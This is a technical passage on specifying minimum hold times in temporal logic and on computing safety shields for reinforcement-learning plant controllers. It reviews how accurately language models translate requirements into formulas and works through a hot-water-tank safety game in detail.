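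MTL is the easiest of these forms to compare with a data sheet because it states the hold time in seconds, but many tools do not accept it. In *A Property Specification Pattern Catalog for Real-Time System Verification with UPPAAL*, Vogel, Carwehl and colleagues (2022) examined 185 variants of common requirements. They found that UPPAAL, a widely used program for checking timed automata, can express only four of them directly, and minimum duration is not among the four. UPPAAL's query language has no operators with time intervals and allows almost no nesting. Their tool therefore generates an observer, a small extra automaton that runs alongside the plant model and enters an error state when the requirement fails. UPPAAL then only has to check whether the error state is reachable. They tested the tool on three published systems and reproduced the earlier results, but none of the requirements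 they tested was a minimum duration, so the tests provide little evidence about that observer.

OpenModelica's *Modelica_Requirements.ChecksInFixedWindow.MinDuration* is a ready-made check for minimum hold times in simulations. If an engineer sets both of its inputs to "the valve is closed", it tests whether each closed period lasts at least the required time. Its output is "undecided" until the period reaches that time or ends too soon. It can detect violations but cannot prevent them.

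The pump model of Cassez and colleagues prevents early switching by having no transition for it, so their algorithm never evaluates that option. This is fine for a controller computed from the model. With a shield, the hold time has to go into the specification, not the plant abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any behaviour outside the abstraction as a win for the controller, since the shield has to work only in plants that match the abstraction. If the abstraction says that the valve cannot close within three seconds of opening, and the learner closes it after one, the shield treats this as a modelling error and lets the action through.

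### Growth with the sampling rate

The two-hour hold that spans 24 steps of five minutes spans 7,200 steps of one second. The automaton needs a state for each count and each setting, about 2n safe states for n steps. If several actuators each have a hold time, it has to keep all their counts at once, so the numbers multiply. The following figures are simple arithmetic:

| Hold time | Step | Steps in the hold | Safe states, one actuator | Safe states, two actuators |
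|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1 second | 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 hours | 5 minutes | 24 | 48 | 2,304 |
| 2 hours | 1 minute | 120 | 240 | 57,600 |
| 2 hours | 1 second | 7,200 | 14,400 | 207,360,000 |

The algorithm that computes a shield combines these states with those of the plant abstraction, so a tank model with 100 levels makes each state count up to 100 times as large.

The growth is still much slower than the doubly exponential worst case for translating LTL into automata. An engineer can also skip the translation and write the counter directly as an automaton, because the method of Alshiekh and colleagues accepts any safety automaton. If the engineer does use a formula, it is better to nest it. The second half of a 24-step formula contains 299 X operators when written out as XX *close* ∧ XXX *close* and so on, but only 24 when nested as XX(*close* ∧ X(*close* ∧ …)).

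If a plant's valves need a decision every second but its chillers do not, the specification can let the chillers switch only at five-minute marks, so that each chiller needs 48 states. The automaton must also track which of the 300 seconds between marks it is in, but all chillers can share that count. Two chillers then need 300 × 48 × 48 = 691,200 states instead of 207 million. The restriction saves nothing for a single chiller, which still needs 300 × 48 = 14,400 states.

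With clocks, a program such as UPPAAL can handle a whole range of values together instead of counting steps one by one. However, every actuator with a hold time needs its own clock, and extra clocks also add a lot of computation. Enforcing a hold time on its own takes little computation, because it needs only a timer for each actuator. The step counts become a problem only when an algorithm has to work out how a hold time interacts with other limits, such as those on a tank's level.

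### Unequal times and limits on starts

A machine's minimum run time may be longer than its minimum off time, so the two formulas can have different lengths. The automaton then has one state for each time step of either hold. With five-minute steps, a compressor that must run for at least 30 minutes and stay off for at least 10 needs 6 + 2 = 8 safe states.

The wording of a limit does not always make clear which times it restricts. The chillers in Luo and colleagues' system may not turn on and off more than once every two hours. If this means that a chiller must stay on or off for at least two hours after each switch, a full cycle of running and resting takes at least four hours. If it only means that two starts must be at least two hours apart, a chiller may run for 20 minutes and rest for 100. The second reading needs a clock that resets only when the chiller starts, and it sets no minimum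 run time.

Other rules limit the number of starts. Cassez and colleagues add a counter to their pump model that allows at most two starts in each 20-second cycle. In LTL, with *s* short for *off* ∧ X *on*, a limit of two starts over the whole trace is

G(¬*s* ∨ XG(¬*s* ∨ XG ¬*s*)).

Each additional start the rule allows adds a level of nesting to the formula. Vogel and colleagues again replace the formula with an observer, which counts the events and enters its error state when the count exceeds the limit.

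A counter that resets on the hour can't enforce a limit of two starts in any 60 minutes, because it allows two starts just before eleven o'clock and two more just after. To enforce the limit, the automaton has to record when each of the last two starts happened. At one-minute steps, there are well over 1,500 possible pairs of times. A timed automaton needs only two clocks, one for each recorded start.

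A learner also has to avoid using up its allowance too early. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a controller that may legally choose the action "off" only a limited number of times. An ordinary learner did not find an effective policy within a million time steps, so the paper tries permitting "off" only when forecast consumption is above a threshold. This rule saves the few permitted uses for times when they are likely to be worth most, but it does not enforce the limit itself.

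### Emergency stops

The formulas of Alshiekh and colleagues have no exception for emergencies. Suppose the valve must close at once when an operator presses a stop button, written G(*stop* → *close*). If someone presses the button one second after the valve opened, this formula requires the valve to be closed, but the hold formula requires it to be open. Since the controller cannot prevent anyone from pressing the button, the two formulas together are unrealizable.

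The obvious repair is to replace *open* with *open* ∨ *stop* in the second half of the opening rule:

G((*close* ∧ X *open*) → (XX(*open* ∨ *stop*) ∧ XXX(*open* ∨ *stop*))).

This does not work either. Suppose the valve opens at step 1 and someone presses the button at step 2 only. The valve closes at step 2, as it should. At step 3, *stop* is false again, so the formula requires the valve to be open. But the closing rule requires it to stay closed until step 4. The exception has to end the hold for good:

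G((*close* ∧ X *open*) → XX(*stop* ∨ (*open* ∧ X(*open* ∨ *stop*)))).

The valve now has to stay open at step 2 unless the button is pressed then, and the formula constrains step 3 only if the button was not pressed at step 2. In the automaton, pressing the button lets the valve go from "Open 1" or "Open 2" to "Closed 1" without an error. In a timed automaton, the exception is a second transition from open to closed that tests the stop signal instead of the clock. All three versions assume that the controller can read the button and close the valve within the same step.

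The exception should depend on a signal that the learned controller cannot influence, such as a stop button. A condition like "the level is above 95 litres" is unsuitable, because the controller could let the tank fill up to 95 litres whenever an early switch would save energy.

In many plants, the stop button cuts power to the valve without going through the controller. The last command may then be "open" while the valve is closed. A counter that reads only commands will miss this closure and may let the valve reopen too soon, so it needs to read the valve's actual position too.

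### What the learner has to see

Most reinforcement learning methods assume the Markov property, which means that the current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next. A shield with a hidden counter violates this assumption. For example, suppose a tank holds 50 litres and its valve is open. If the learner chooses "close" within two seconds of opening the valve, the shield keeps it open and the level may keep rising. After that, the same action closes the valve and the level does not rise. A learner that observes only the level and the valve's setting cannot distinguish these cases, so it estimates the effect of closing as an average of the two. That average shifts whenever the learner changes how often it switches the valve.

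Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner receives the shield's state along with the plant's. Their argument that learning still converges depends on this assumption, because the plant and the shield together do have the Markov property. They make an exception for simple invariants, where the specification automaton stores no history, provided that the latest reading also determines the state of the abstraction. Safety does not depend on what the learner receives, so a shield added to a finished controller will still enforce the valve's hold time.

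The missing counter may also help explain why penalties for frequent switching worked so badly for Wong and colleagues. If a penalty depends on the time since the last switch but the learner's input doesn't include that time, the same action in the same apparent state sometimes brings a large penalty and sometimes none.

Varricchione and colleagues prove a similar result for past-time conditions. If the learner's input includes which parts of the conditions are currently true, the learner can choose each action from its current input alone and still learn the best policy that the conditions allow. In general, the number of possible states grows exponentially with the length of the conditions, but for a hold time it grows far more slowly. With a 24-step hold, the parts of the conditions record the current setting and the 23 before it. A controller that respects the hold can have switched at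 most once in that time, so after the first two hours only 48 combinations can occur, the same as the counter's number of safe states. An engineer can give the learner the same information as two inputs, the current setting and the number of minutes since the last switch, capped at 120.

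## Checking that a formula says what the engineer meant

Many written limits can mean several things, like the two-hour rule for chillers. "The pump must run for at least two minutes" may apply to each run, or to the total running time if that is what matters for a purpose such as flushing a pipe. The two minutes may start when the controller sends the command, or only when a sensor confirms that liquid is flowing. The sentence also doesn't specify whether a trip, an automatic shutdown that protects the motor, may cut a run short.

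Let *on* mean that the controller commands the pump to run, *flow* that the sensor confirms flow, and *trip* that the protective shutdown is active. With one step a minute and commands that last until the next step, the readings become:

- Every run: G((¬*on* ∧ X *on*) → XX *on*)
- In total: F(*on* ∧ XF *on*)
- From confirmed flow: G((¬*flow* ∧ X *flow*) → X(*on* ∧ X *on*))
- Every run, unless it trips: G((¬*on* ∧ X *on*) → XX(*on* ∨ *trip*))

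The formula for the total is not even a safety property, because the pump can always make up the missing time later.

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, count a translation as correct only if exactly the same traces satisfy both it and the intended formula. They point out that a syntactically correct formula can still fail this test. The test is difficult to apply in practice because the intended formula exists only in the engineer's head.

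### Hand-made traces

An engineer who cannot read the formulas can still judge whether a particular behaviour is acceptable. In each of these traces the pump is off at the start and stays off after the last run:

| Trace | Every run | In total | From confirmed flow | Unless it trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One two-minute run, flow at once | true | true | true | true |
| Two separate one-minute runs, flow at once | false | true | false | false |
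| One two-minute run, flow confirmed a minute late | true | true | false | true |
| One run that trips after a minute | false | false | false | true |

No two columns are the same, so the engineer's verdicts on these four traces match either one formula or none. An engineer who wants to count from confirmed flow but also allow trips would accept only the first and last traces. None of the four formulas gives that result, so someone has to write a fifth. Software can find traces like these by searching for a trace that satisfies one formula and violates another.

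Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service*, used hand-made traces on a system that keeps people out of radiation areas at GSI, a German accelerator centre. The system runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats a fixed cycle of reading sensors, running its program and setting outputs. The program relied on manufacturer's functions whose code is secret, so the team wrote equivalents. They simulated each function and drew its inputs and outputs over time, and software converted the drawing into input values and expected outputs for every cycle. In a simplified example, an error signal had to appear if a fault lasted two cycles and stay on until somebody acknowledged it. These expected values can be used to test a formula as well as a program, but they cover only the situations that somebody drew.

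### Plant history

Replaying months of recorded readings tests the formula on situations that nobody thought of. Someone then has to check every reported violation, because the cause may be a sensor dropout, an error in the formula, or acceptable behaviour missing from the documentation instead of a fault in the plant.

Fink, Mavridou and colleagues encountered most of these cases in *Verifying PLC Programs via Monitors*, where they checked two PLC programs at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. However, they searched the programs' possible behaviours instead of replaying records. In a safety program for a small accelerator, the checks revealed design bugs and inaccurate formulas. In a library used in hundreds of installations, two properties taken from the documentation failed because of behaviour that was correct but undocumented.

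Replaying plant records is a good way to expose formulas that are too strict. If a formula is too weak, replay shows no violations, which is also the result for a well-run plant. To catch weak formulas, engineers can include records of known incidents or alter a good record so that it breaks the requirement, for example by shortening a pump run to one minute, and check whether replay shows a violation.

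### Implications that are true for the wrong reason

Suppose the pipe is blocked. The controller starts the pump, detects no flow and stops it after a minute. The formula that counts from confirmed flow is vacuously true of this trace, because *flow* never becomes true and so the implication never applies.

A mistake in units has the same effect. If a level sensor reports cubic metres, a full 100-litre tank reads 0.1, so a rule that begins "if the level is above 90" is true whatever the valve does. The same can happen with the hold-time rule for a slow-moving valve.

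If G ¬*condition* holds on the traces used to check an implication, the condition never occurred and the implication has not had a real test. For PLC code, one can check whether the condition can occur at all. PLCverif, CERN's tool for checking PLC programs against formal requirements, has a ready-made check for this. *Automated Verification of Programmable Logic Controller Programs against Structured Natural Language Requirements* (Ádám, Lopez-Miguel et al., 2023) lists it as "reachability", or whether a given expression can be true at the end of some cycle.

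A condition that does occur can still be the wrong one. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave language models a requirement that permits manual override except in two special situations. The models often produced a formula of this kind:

G((*automatic* ∧ ¬*situation1* ∧ ¬*situation2*) → X *override*).

This formula requires the override to be available outside the special situations but doesn't restrict it during them, when it should be banned. The correct formula would be G((*situation1* ∨ *situation2*) → ¬*override*). The test for vacuous truth doesn't reveal the error in the first formula, because its condition is true in ordinary operation. Revealing it requires checking the formula against a bad trace, in which the override is available during a special situation, and seeing that the formula accepts it.

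### Formulas that contradict each other

A set of formulas is consistent if at least one trace satisfies all of them. Consistency is easy to check, but the check is often too weak, because a pump that never starts satisfies every rule about minimum runs. For example, many traces satisfy both the rule that every run last at least two minutes and G(*low* → ¬*on*), which protects the pump from running dry. But if the level becomes low one minute after the pump starts, the first rule requires the pump to be on and the second requires it to be off.

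The engineer can find such conflicts by adding the awkward situation as a formula of its own:

F(¬*on* ∧ X *on* ∧ XX *low*).

No trace satisfies all three formulas, so one of the limits needs an exception. Alternatively, the controller could avoid the situation by not starting the pump when the level is nearly low. Checking whether it can do so is a realizability problem and requires a plant model.

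### Structured requirement languages

Engineers can restrict the English they start from instead of testing a formula after it is written. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) translates sentences in a restricted English called FRETish into temporal logic. According to Ádám and colleagues, a sentence has up to six parts: a scope (such as an operating mode), a condition, the component responsible, the word "shall", a timing and a response. The 8 scopes, 10 timings and optional condition give 160 combinations, each with its own formula template. A formal proof covers the algorithm that generates the templates. FRET also explains each sentence in words and diagrams and has a simulator for trying it on traces.

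CERN first released PLCverif internally in 2019 and as open source in September 2020 (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*). Before the tool was connected to FRET, users filled in the blanks of a few fixed patterns, whose names could mislead. For example, "leads to" takes two expressions and sounds as if the second must follow the first, but its formula requires the second to have been true earlier.

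FRETish gives words exact meanings that an ordinary reader may not expect. In the version that Ádám and colleagues describe, a sentence without a timing means "eventually", so "When the level is high, the controller shall close the valve" sets no deadline. This makes it a liveness property, which a shield cannot enforce. Adding "immediately" sets a deadline, but "when" refers only to the moment the level becomes high, so the valve could open again one step later with the level still high. The version Fink and colleagues use has "whenever" for a rule that applies at every step.

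One of their requirements shows a complete translation. It comes from the accelerator's safety program and resembles a minimum hold time: the controller may ground the system only if both power supplies have been off for at least *t* milliseconds. With readable names in place of the program's variables, the FRETish sentence is:

Whenever *grounded* & !*request* the controller shall immediately satisfy persisted(*t*, *both_off*).

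FRET turns this into a formula about the past:

H((*grounded* ∧ ¬*request*) → H[0,*t*] *both_off*).

H is the backward-looking counterpart of G and means "at every step so far". H[0,*t*] covers the current step and every step up to *t* before it.

The formula includes an exception that the English sentence does not. If an operator has asked for grounding (*Request*), the formula imposes no condition on the power supplies. Fink and colleagues do not explain this exception. It may well be right, but an engineer who approved only the English sentence has not approved it. The word "whenever" also matters. If the controller grounds the system after a long pause and then switches a supply back on while the system is still grounded, the formula is false from that step. A version with "upon" would stay true because it applies only at the moment of grounding.

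Fink and colleagues checked the program for three values of *t*, assuming a cycle of 100 milliseconds. The requirement held for 500 and 2,000 milliseconds and failed for 3,000. They expected the failure, since the program's timer is set to 2,000 milliseconds. Including a check that should fail is a useful precaution, because a vacuous formula would have held for all three values.

Their method evaluates H[0,*n*] with a counter that resets to *n* whenever a supply is on and falls by one in each cycle with both supplies off. The condition counts as true when the counter is at zero. As printed, this rule is one cycle too lenient. If *n* is 5 and a supply was last on in cycle 0, the counter reaches zero in cycle 5, but H[0,5] still covers cycle 0 then and should only become true in cycle 6. With *n* = 0, the counter never leaves zero, so it could never report a violation. The software may differ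 from the printed rule, and testing it on a hand-made trace of seven cycles would show whether it does.

FRETish cannot express some requirements because it does not allow arbitrary nesting of temporal operators and its time intervals must begin at zero. Timed requirements are also difficult to check. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a competing tool, criticises PLCverif because one of its main checkers runs into too many states on programs with timers or counters. Fink and colleagues avoided this problem by using a different checker, which proved the 500 and 2,000 millisecond cases in less than six seconds each.

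Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that formalising the requirements at GSI reduced ambiguity, though they did not measure by how much. Separate teams wrote the requirements, the program and the verification. This probably helped, because someone who did not write a sentence is more likely to notice that it can be read in two ways.

### Translation by language models

Language models can translate ordinary English directly into formulas, but they make mistakes. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, collected 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. Without any examples, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the atomic propositions but often combined them wrongly, and it translated only 49 of the requirements (44%) correctly.

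One requirement is to keep using a weighted average of two sensors "unless" the system switches to a single module or GPS returns. GPT-4o translated "unless" as "while neither is the case". The reference formula uses U, so the first such event ends the obligation. For a pump that must stay on "unless it trips", GPT-4o's reading would require the pump to run again as soon as the trip clears. FRETish defines "unless" as "when not", which is closer to GPT-4o's reading, so specialists don't agree on the word. The reference formula also has a flaw, because U makes it false if neither event ever happens, as with the cash machine.

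Ma and colleagues did better by splitting the work. A language model breaks the requirement into a tree of scopes, relations and propositions, and fixed rules turn the tree into LTL. With this method, 88.4% of the formulas were correct. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes a similar improvement using FRETish as the intermediate step, and cites earlier work in which structured intermediate forms gave gains of 18 to 43%.

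Newcomb and Ochoa had six newer models make five attempts at each of 15 requirements from published software documents, for a total of 450 formulas. Single-attempt accuracy ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement (32 cases). Other errors included badly formulated propositions (29), formulas that could be true although the requirement was violated (23), and missing temporal operators (18). Only 2 formulas had incorrect syntax, so a syntax checker would have caught almost none of the errors. More attempts usually produced at least one correct formula, but someone then has to recognise it. Fifteen requirements are too few to rank the models reliably.

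Requirements with numbers are harder. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 28,880 requirements in English and Chinese with STL formulas. Of these requirements, 73% need a calculation, such as converting units or durations. For example, "within half an hour" becomes the interval [0,1800] in seconds, and 10,000 feet becomes 3,048 metres. They also trained a small model, also called ReasonSTL, that uses ordinary software for these calculations.

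| Test | ReasonSTL | Claude Opus 4.7 | DeepSeek-V4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English requirements, automatic match with the reference | 51% | 26% | 31% | 22% |
| 100 English requirements, judged by people | 53% | 53% | 50% | not tested |
| About 200 requirements written by people, automatic match | 54% | 53% | 51% | not tested |

ReasonSTL's large lead in the first row disappears when people judge the formulas' meaning. It had trained on requirements from the same templates as that row's test, and automatic matching can reject a correct formula that is written differently. With 100 requirements, differences of a few points are not meaningful. More importantly, every model got nearly half of the requirements wrong.

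Ye and colleagues list invented operators, faulty conversions and confused signals as typical errors of the general models. ReasonSTL's errors came mainly from ambiguous events, such as whether "rises above 90" describes a crossing or any time spent above 90. A faulty time bound is easy to overlook. "Within 10 minutes" is F[0,10] in a tool that measures time in minutes and F[0,600] in one that uses seconds, so a model that writes F[0,10] for the second tool sets a limit of ten seconds.

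Schön and colleagues' translator chooses operators and propositions from fixed lists instead of generating free text, so every output is well formed. It made 3.6 times fewer errors on instructions for a mine rover than the most accurate language model they had trained on the same data. However, it produces plain LTL, so it does not address time bounds in minutes or seconds.

### Learning formulas from recorded behaviour

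If nobody has written the limit down, an algorithm can look for a formula in recorded behaviour, usually the shortest one that is true of the good traces and false of the bad ones, with a small share of exceptions. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) extends this to records with faulty readings. For each recorded trace, it considers all traces that differ from it in at most *k* truth values, and at least one of these has to fit the formula. With two propositions, two steps and *k* = 1, there are five candidates: the recorded trace and the four obtained by changing one value.

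Fahim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated air-conditioning system with a known rule, G((*hot* ∧ *occupied*) → X *cooling*), which means that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the cooling must be on at the next step. In three of four tests the algorithm returned G(*cooling* → *occupied*), and in the fourth it returned a convoluted formula that is hard to interpret. They acknowledge that the first formula reverses the implication and omits the temperature, but consider the result closer to the intended behaviour than what older methods found.

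The learned rule would be useless as a limit for a controller, because leaving the cooling off all day in a hot, crowded room satisfies it. If the room is hot and occupied at one step and everyone then leaves, the learned rule even prohibits cooling at the next step, when the true rule requires it. In another test, the true formula was G ¬*x*, the simplest form of a plant limit, but the algorithm returned ¬*x*, which restricts only the first step. Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary.

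The main obstacle is that plant records contain few bad traces, which better algorithms would not change. If all the traces are good, a formula that permits everything fits them perfectly. The algorithm then needs another criterion, such as choosing the tightest bounds that fit the data. For a tank whose level has always stayed between 12 and 96 litres, this gives G(12 ≤ *level* ≤ 96), although the tank overflows only at 100 and its lower limit is 1. Those bounds describe how cautious the operators were. Learned bounds can also be too loose. If operators have often run a pump rated for 30 litres a minute at 32, the learned limit is 32, and more data of the same kind will not lower it, because flow readings do not show the resulting wear on the pump.

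## Computing which actions are safe: the hot water storage tank

Even a correct formula does not directly show which commands are safe, because a command can make a violation unavoidable several seconds before it happens. For example, if a tank is nearly full and its valve has to stay open for three seconds once opened, opening the valve makes an overflow unavoidable.

Alshiekh and colleagues work through this problem for a hot water storage tank that holds 100 litres. While the inflow valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second. While it is closed, nothing flows in. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second, whatever the valve does. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the level in a way that nobody knows in advance. The learned controller has to find out how to run the tank with little energy, without letting it overflow or run dry and without moving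 the valve too often. The specification has four parts:

G(*level* > 0) ∧ G(*level* < 100)
∧ G((*open* ∧ X *close*) → (XX *close* ∧ XXX *close*))
∧ G((*close* ∧ X *open*) → (XX *open* ∧ XXX *open*))

The last two parts are the hold-time formulas, whose automaton has six safe states, from "Open 1" to "Closed 3 or more". For the full specification, the automaton also enters the error state if the level is below 1 litre or above 99 litres. Levels are in whole litres from here on, so these limits match the formula, which requires a level above 0 and below 100.

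### A coarse model of the tank

To plan ahead, an algorithm needs to know how the level can change. It gets this from the plant abstraction, a coarse finite model that must allow everything the real plant can do and may allow more. The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each level from 0 to 99 litres. In one second, the level can change as follows:

- With the valve open, it stays the same or rises by 1 or 2 litres. It stays the same if 1 litre flows in and 1 flows out, and it rises by 2 if 2 flow in and none flows out.
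- With the valve closed, it stays the same or falls by 1 litre.

The abstraction contains no probabilities and nothing about the heater. Koenighofer and colleagues note that omitting everything irrelevant to safety can make a model much smaller. One can then compute a shield even when the plant is too complex to compute the best controller from a model.

Formally, the abstraction is also a safety automaton. It reads the controller's actions and the observed levels, and it must stay in its safe states on every trace the real plant can produce. If the tank gained 3 litres in one second, the abstraction would enter its own error state, showing that the model is wrong.

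### The safety game

The next step combines the two automata. Each state of the combined machine consists of a level and a valve count, such as "40 litres, Closed 2". With 100 levels and 6 counts, there are 600 states. Alshiekh and colleagues add one error state for all violations of the specification and one "paradise state" for all plant behaviour outside the abstraction, for a total of 602.

These are the states of a safety game between the controller and the plant. Every second, the controller chooses "open" or "close", and the plant responds with any change of level that the abstraction allows. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. Treating the plant as an opponent covers the worst case.

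The order of moves matters because a controller that knew the next second's flows could take risks that a real one can't. In the formal definition by Alshiekh and colleagues, the plant moves first, but they also state that the shield allows only actions that are safe whatever the next observation is, which amounts to the controller moving first. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses the same tank and lets the controller move first.

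The winning region is the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever. Koenighofer and colleagues describe the usual algorithm for computing it, which starts with the error state as the only losing state. The algorithm then marks as losing every state in which, whatever the controller does, the plant can move the game into a losing state. It repeats this step until it finds no new losing states, and the remaining states are the winning region. The computing time grows linearly with the size of the game.

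One can do this by hand for the tank. The six states with a level of 0 already violate the lower limit, which leaves 594. Among these, the algorithm finds the following losing states:

| Round | Valve count | Losing levels | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open 1 or Open 2 | 98 and 99 | The valve has to stay open, and the level can rise by 2 |
| 1 | Closed 1 or Closed 2 | 1 | The valve has to stay closed, and the level can fall by 1 |
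| 2 | Open 1 | 96 and 97 | One second later, the state can be Open 2 at 98 or 99 |
| 2 | Closed 1 | 2 | One second later, the state can be Closed 2 at 1 |

The third round adds no losing states. For example, if the valve has been closed for three seconds at 94 litres, opening it could lead to "Open 1" at 96, but the controller can leave it closed. So only 9 of the 594 states are losing, which fits Alshiekh and colleagues' remark that most states are winning and a few are not.

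The shield allows an action if every state that it can lead to is in the winning region. During a hold, this leaves only the current setting. After three seconds, the level decides:

| Valve | Switching is safe at | Keeping the setting is safe at |
|---|---|---|
| Closed for 3 seconds or more | 93 litres or less | 2 litres or more |
| Open for 3 seconds or more | 4 litres or more | 97 litres or less |

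At every level, at least one of the two actions is safe. If the level is 1 litre and the valve is closed, the controller must open the valve and keep it open until the level reaches 4 litres. This may take a long time, because the level stays the same while 1 litre flows in and 1 litre flows out.

### Where 93 and 4 come from

The two switching thresholds also follow from a short calculation. Once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds, and the level can rise by 3 × 2 = 6 litres in that time. The level must not exceed 99 litres, so the valve may open only at 99 − 6 = 93 litres or less. If it opens at 94, the next three levels can be 96, 98 and 100.

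Once the valve closes, the level can fall by 3 × 1 = 3 litres before the valve may open again. The valve may therefore close only when the tank holds at least 1 + 3 = 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues show that if it closes at 3 litres, the level can fall to 2, then to 1, and then below the lower limit in the third second.

In general, let H be the hold time, U the highest permitted level and L the lowest. The valve may

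- open only if *level* ≤ U − H × (largest inflow − smallest outflow),
- close only if *level* ≥ L + H × largest outflow.

The second formula assumes that a closed valve lets nothing in. Both formulas assume that the water level moves no closer to its limit after the hold ends, because the controller can then reverse the valve. For the lower limit, this is true only if an open valve lets water in at least as fast as it can flow out. The tank just meets this condition, since its smallest inflow with the valve open and its largest outflow are both 1 litre a second. If H is not a whole number of time steps, one has to round it up to the next step.

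The thresholds 93 and 4 are derived from the specification, which contains only the levels 0 and 100 and the hold time, and from the flow ranges in the plant abstraction. An engineer who reads "do not open above 93 litres" in a control program therefore cannot check the number against the specification alone. The number becomes wrong if someone fits a valve with a different hold time or a wider inlet pipe. If the flow ranges are inaccurate, the thresholds may be wrong too.

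The calculation assumes that the sensor is exact. If readings can be off by half a litre, the thresholds move inwards by the same amount, to 92.5 and 4.5 litres. This tank needs no further margin for changes between readings, because its level moves in only one direction between consecutive readings.

### Limits that conflict

A specification is realizable if the safety game starts in the winning region, because the controller can then stay safe whatever the plant does.

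The tank's specification is realizable with a three-second hold but not with a 50-second hold, which makes the valve keep each setting for 50 seconds. Opening the valve can then add 100 litres before it may close again, so the tank can overflow even if the valve opens at 1 litre. A controller that never opens the valve fails too, because an outflow of 1 litre a second empties a tank holding 99 litres in 99 seconds. If the valve is open at the start, the controller has to close it at some point to prevent an overflow and then faces the same problem, so every starting state is losing.

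The general formulas show how the room for manoeuvre shrinks as the hold gets longer:

| Hold time | Valve may open at | Valve may close at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 93 litres or less | 4 litres or more |
| 10 seconds | 79 litres or less | 11 litres or more |
| 30 seconds | 39 litres or less | 31 litres or more |
| 49 seconds | 1 litre | 50 litres or more |
| 50 seconds | no permitted level | 51 litres or more |

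The four limits with a 50-second hold can all be satisfied at once, for example by a tank that stays at 50 litres with the valve always open and 1 litre a second flowing in and out. A consistency check would therefore not detect a problem. The limits conflict only when the flows can vary and the controller cannot influence them.

Unlimited demand can also make it impossible for any controller to guarantee the lower limit, even with no hold time. A household that may draw 20 litres a minute indefinitely can empty any tank whose valve lets in at most 3 litres a minute. The engineer would have to add an assumption about the total amount drawn, for example that it is at most 60 litres in any hour, and check that it is true of the household.

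*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) reports that shield specifications are usually unrealizable at first, often because requirements contradict each other. Knowing only that a specification is unrealizable doesn't help an engineer find the problem, so the paper's method searches for a short sequence of plant moves that leads to a violation. In the paper's example, the plant chooses a whole number *x* at each step and the controller chooses a whole number *y*. If *x* is below 2, *y* must be above 1 at the next step. If *x* is 2 or more, *y* must be below *x* at the same step. The plant can force a violation by choosing 1 and then 2, because at the second step *y* would have to be a whole number above 1 and below 2.

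This explanation is unconditional, because the plant's moves are the same whatever the controller does. Rodríguez and colleagues also look for conditional explanations, in which the plant's moves depend on the controller's. The argument for the 50-second hold is conditional, because 1 litre a second flows out while the valve is closed, but as soon as it opens, 2 flow in and none flows out. Their method searches only up to a chosen number of steps, and here it would need many, because the controller can delay the violation for up to 99 seconds if the valve is closed at 50 litres and free to move.

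Koenighofer and colleagues note that no shield exists if no action is safe, and that the practical remedy is to lower the requirements where possible. For the tank, changing the plant may be better. A flow restrictor that caps the inflow at 1.9 litres a second would be enough, because the inflow would then add at most 95 litres in 50 seconds.

The method of Alshiekh and colleagues works only with a finite number of states and actions. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the realizability check to continuous quantities, such as an exact level or an adjustable pump speed. The check runs before deployment and treats the sensor readings and the recorded history as outside the controller's influence.

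### Allowing a small risk

In a worst-case game, unlikely events count as much as likely ones. Koenighofer and colleagues acknowledge that this can be too cautious, and describe shields that allow a small risk. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of an action as the probability of a violation if the controller takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield allows every action whose risk is at or below a chosen threshold.

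Waga and colleagues give the tank probabilities. With the valve open, the inflow is 1 or 2 litres with equal probability, and the outflow is always 0 or 1 with equal probability. The risks near the thresholds are then easy to work out:

- Opening at 94 litres causes an overflow only if the level rises by 2 three times in a row. Each rise has a probability of 1/4, so the risk is 1/64, or about 1.6%.
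- Opening at 95 litres causes an overflow if the level rises by 5 or 6 in three seconds, which has a probability of 7/64, or about 11%.
- Closing at 3 litres causes a violation if 1 litre flows out three times in a row, which has a probability of 1/8, or 12.5%.

With a risk threshold of 5%, the valve could open at up to 94 litres instead of 93, and the lower threshold would stay at 4.

The extra litre is hardly worth the risk for this tank. The threshold applies to each decision separately, so the shield allows the same risk again at the next one. A controller that opens the valve a hundred times at 94 litres has a 79% chance of at least one overflow. The calculation also assumes that the flows are independent from one second to the next, but a household that is running a bath will probably still be running it a second later.

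Probabilities are more useful in states where no action is completely safe. Pranger and Könighofer call these states dangerous, and their shield then allows only the actions with the lowest risk. The worst-case shield has no action to allow if the tank starts at 97 litres with a valve that has just opened. It guarantees safety only from starting states in the winning region.

### Before or after the learner

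A shield can be placed before or after the learner. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the learner a list of safe actions at every step, and the learner chooses from it. When the tank holds 95 litres and the valve has been closed for three seconds, the list contains only "close". A post-posed shield, or post-shield, checks the learner's chosen action and, if it is unsafe, sends a safe one to the plant instead.

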